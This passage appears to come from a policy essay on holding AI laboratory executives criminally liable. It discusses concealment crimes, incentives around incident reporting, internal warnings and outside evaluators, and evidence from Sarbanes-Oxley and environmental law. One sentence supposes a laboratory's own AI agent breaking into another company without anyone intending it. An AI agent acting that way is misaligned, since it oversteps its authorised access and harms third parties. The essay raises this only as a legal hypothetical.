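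The two crimes have gaps that matter for AI. Obstruction requires an investigation that the defendant knows about. The Ninth Circuit also did not decide whether Sullivan personally had a duty to tell the FTC about the breach, because Uber clearly had that duty and he caused the company to violate it.

Misprision requires that someone else has committed a felony, as the hackers had in Sullivan's case. If a laboratory's own AI agent breaks into another company without anyone intending it, there may be no felony to conceal. An executive who concealed such an incident before any investigation began might have committed neither misprision nor obstruction, although reporting rules or securities law could still apply.

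### Incident reports

An incident report helps other companies avoid the same mistake, but it also alerts prosecutors to the harm and makes it harder for the executive to claim surprise next time. Suppose the penalty for an incident is 100 and investigators discover one in ten hidden incidents. The expected penalty is then 10 for hiding an incident and 100 for reporting it. To make reporting the better choice, lawmakers would have to cut the penalty for reported incidents below 10, raise the penalty for hidden ones above 1,000, or do some of both.

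*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) recommends high penalties for companies, with substantial reductions for a company that monitors its staff, investigates problems and reports them. The company should still pay something, so that it takes the cost of harm into account when deciding how much of a risky activity to undertake. Arlen and Kraakman thought neither the federal sentencing guidelines nor state laws that kept environmental audits confidential got this balance right.

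Hamdani and Klement argue that the threat of destroying a professional firm may discourage it from looking for misconduct. The "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders and Casar bill could have the same effect, because an AI laboratory that finds a forbidden project in its own records might end up worse off than if it had never searched.

If officers were personally liable for each intrusion their company found, with no credit for finding it, their lawyers might advise against searches like the one Anthropic made of its own records after the Hugging Face breach.

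Aviation offers a partial solution. An American pilot who reports an unintentional rule violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. An AI law could protect officers who promptly report near misses, while still punishing those who hide them or ignore their lessons.

### Internal warnings and outside evaluators

Where the law punishes recklessness, a written warning protects the employee who sends it but increases the legal risk to the executive who receives it. Robbie Miller's email about Uber's test cars, for example, could have become evidence in a criminal trial. Managers may then ask staff to raise concerns by phone, and staff may start warning about everything. Either change makes the executive less likely to notice an important warning.

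A defence for taking reasonable steps would give executives a reason to want warnings if it covered those who investigate a serious warning and record why they accepted or rejected it. A good answer to a warning would then protect them better than never having received one.

Outside evaluators are harder to ignore than employees, since they keep their own copy of the results. An executive who is liable only for what he knows may give them a narrow task or not hire them. One who is liable for failing to prevent harm has reason to want a thorough evaluation. But if the law accepts any outside evaluation as proof of care, he will prefer a lenient evaluator. Regulators could prevent this by approving evaluators or choosing them for the company.

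The same applies to AI evaluators, which laboratories increasingly use to test their models. Petrin notes that the corporate law provisions letting directors rely in good faith on certain experts do not cover AI tools. Those provisions concern directors' duties to their own company, but a criminal court might also give less weight to an executive's trust in an AI evaluator than to trust in a qualified human specialist.

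### Recruitment and relocation

People who risk punishment at work usually want more pay. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the company has to add $1,000 to the employee's expected annual pay to compensate for a 1 per cent chance of a $100,000 fine, which is a small amount to pay for greater care. Compensating people for a risk of prison is much harder, especially if they expect to behave well but fear that a court will wrongly convict them.

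The heaviest burden could fall on safety staff, who know most about the dangers. If they can be held liable for what they know, even if they tried to stop a release, the most cautious candidates may refuse the job. Axios reported that Sullivan's case split the cybersecurity profession. Security chiefs who disclose breaches honestly have little reason to fear the precedent, because Sullivan had lied to his own chief executive, but people choosing a career may not make that distinction.

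Companies could also move their riskiest work abroad. Under ControlAI's draft, a British laboratory could escape the ban by carrying out a forbidden project entirely overseas. Moving is less useful when the offence is selling a dangerous product in a country, because the company would also have to give up its customers there. Executives based abroad can also be arrested when they enter the country, as Pavel Durov was in France.

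The threat to leave is therefore more credible against a single state or a small country than against the United States, where the leading American laboratories have most of their staff and investors. It is also more credible against a ban on development than against a duty to test products before selling them.

### How executives have responded to other laws

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the most closely studied American attempt to make executives personally answerable for what their companies report. Congress passed it in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their company's accounts, and those who wilfully make a false certification can face up to 20 years in prison.

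*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) tracked how American companies manipulated their profits from 1987 to 2005. Manipulation through accounting estimates increased until 2002. It then fell, and companies began to rely more on changing how they ran the business, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to reach a profit target. Such changes can harm the company, but they are hard to prosecute because the reported figures are true.

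This fits the theory's prediction that people who face punishment for one kind of conduct will move to a similar kind that the law doesn't punish. But personal liability may not be the cause, because the Act also created a new audit regulator and imposed stricter internal controls, and the scandals themselves had frightened managers. The study also has no comparison group of similar companies that the Act did not affect.

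*Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) compares American companies with British and Canadian ones. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American companies took less risk relative to the others, investing less and holding more cash. The study can't separate the effect of requiring executives to certify financial reports from the effects of the rest of the Act. At AI developers, less risk-taking could mean fewer reckless releases, but it could also mean less spending on safety research with uncertain results.

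Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company with a huge accounting fraud, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule. Five of the company's former chief financial officers pleaded guilty. Scrushy said his subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him of every charge. Prosecutors may struggle to prove what executives knew, even when a law requires those executives to sign their names.

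Britain's Senior Managers Regime does not usually require such proof. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, most of the firms surveyed said it had improved individual behaviour. That is encouraging, but the firms were answering their own regulator, and nobody knows how they would have behaved without the regime.

The best evidence on environmental liability concerns companies rather than directors. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold some parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) found that subsidiaries whose parents gained this protection released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic pollution, apparently because they invested less in controlling it. The study compared them with other subsidiaries, which makes it stronger evidence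 than the British survey. It suggests that an AI developer might also spend less on safety if it could leave the risk with a separate company.

Workplace manslaughter laws are much harder to evaluate. Slabe, who worked on the Australian offences, says they are meant to change industry practice rather than produce many convictions, but any resulting fall in deaths would be difficult to detect. In a state with about 60 workplace deaths a year, chance alone typically moves the total by about eight in either direction. A law that prevented 10 per cent of the deaths would save six lives a year, and researchers might need many years of data to be confident of the effect. Serious AI accidents are rarer still, so researchers would have to look instead at whether companies test more, report more or delay more releases.

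*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the research on deterring corporate crime. It found the most consistent results when governments combined measures such as inspections, penalties and advice, and much weaker evidence for punishment on its own. Inspections would also address the main weakness of knowledge tests, because an executive can't stay ignorant of a flaw once an inspector has found it and told the company in writing.
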